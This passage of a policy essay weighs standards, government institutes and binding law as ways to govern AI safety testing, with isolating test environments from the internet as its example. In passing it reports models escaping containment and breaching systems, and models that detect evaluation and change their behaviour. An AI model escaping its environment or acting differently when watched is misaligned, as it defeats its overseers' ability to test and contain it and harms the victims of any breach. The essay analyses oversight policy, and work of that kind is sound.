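The first failure is the one a standard is best suited to prevent. Checking that a test environment has no route to the internet is a recurring task, everyone wants the same result, and most of the knowledge comes from ordinary computer security. Developers also have little reason to compete on it. Suppose a company sets up 1,000 environments a year and mistakenly leaves 1 per cent of them open to the internet. An independent check that catches nine in ten of these mistakes would reduce the number of open environments from ten to one.

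Even one may be too many when the model inside is good at breaking into computers. A general management standard also offers little protection. Anthropic announced its accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, more than a year before the earliest of these tests. The certificate may not have covered the testing work, and ISO/IEC 42001 contains no detailed rules for isolating a model. A useful standard would need to be more specific and regularly updated as models learned new ways to escape.

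The other failures depend more on what a developer does when it has something to lose. A company that discovers a breach by its own model has to tell the victim, tell the public and perhaps stop profitable work. A standard can list these steps, and a careful company will follow them. Victims could sue a company that skipped them, but only if they knew who had attacked them. An authority can act without the developer's goodwill. The EU's AI Office has since used its powers to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about models that had escaped containment.

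Legal power has limits too. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. An inspector could therefore have every document and still approve a dangerous model. The authority needs someone to develop good test methods as much as the developer does.

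### Three proposals for dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies set processes and that organisations able to make changes quickly write the detailed specifications. For example, SC 42 might require a developer to check the isolation of every test environment, while a government AI institute or a consortium published the specific checks and revised them whenever a model got around the isolation in a new way. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, already have formal links to the ISO/IEC committees on AI. The committees' links with government AI institutes appeared weak at the time of the interviews.

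One argument against replacing ISO and IEC with a new body is that AI developers need outside pressure to adopt safety standards. ISO and IEC can supply some of that pressure because they already have certification systems and standing with regulators. The Internet Engineering Task Force did replace ISO in setting internet standards when ISO's found little support, but internet companies already had a reason to adopt common standards because their networks needed them to function.

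This division fits what standards bodies do well, but it leaves a gap between the two levels. If three organisations publish different isolation checks and the process standard accepts any of them, a developer can choose the easiest. Roberts and Ziosi hope that closer partnerships will make this less common. A public list of accepted specifications would be more reliable, but someone would have to decide what to include.

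A second approach gives government institutes a larger role in developing standards. NIST is already trying this with its zero drafts, as are Singapore's agencies with their project on testing generative AI. Institutes have technical staff and less to gain commercially from lenient standards. However, China is outside their international network, so the network's specifications might not apply to many of the leading models. Institutes without legal powers must also rely on developers for access.

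The third proposal is binding law. Its supporters include the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, and OpenAI, which asked for mandatory national rules the same month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A developer can have a commercial reason to want such rules. In the earlier example, safeguards cost a company €50m a year when a rival is free to skip them, but €20m when the law binds both.

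If standards are missing or inadequate, the AI Act lets the European Commission adopt its own "common specifications" instead. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It had some reason to be cautious. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Writing replacements would take the same scarce expertise.

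The three proposals are partly compatible because a law could require isolation checks, refer to an ISO process for carrying them out, and rely on an institute for the details. They conflict over who controls changes to those details. If a legal duty automatically follows an institute's latest specification, a few technical staff can change legal requirements from one month to the next, but if every change needs a committee ballot or a vote in parliament, the checks will be out of date. A regulator could instead approve each new version after a short public consultation, and emergency changes could lapse unless the regulator confirms them. That would be slower than letting the institute decide, but developers and their critics would know whom to challenge.
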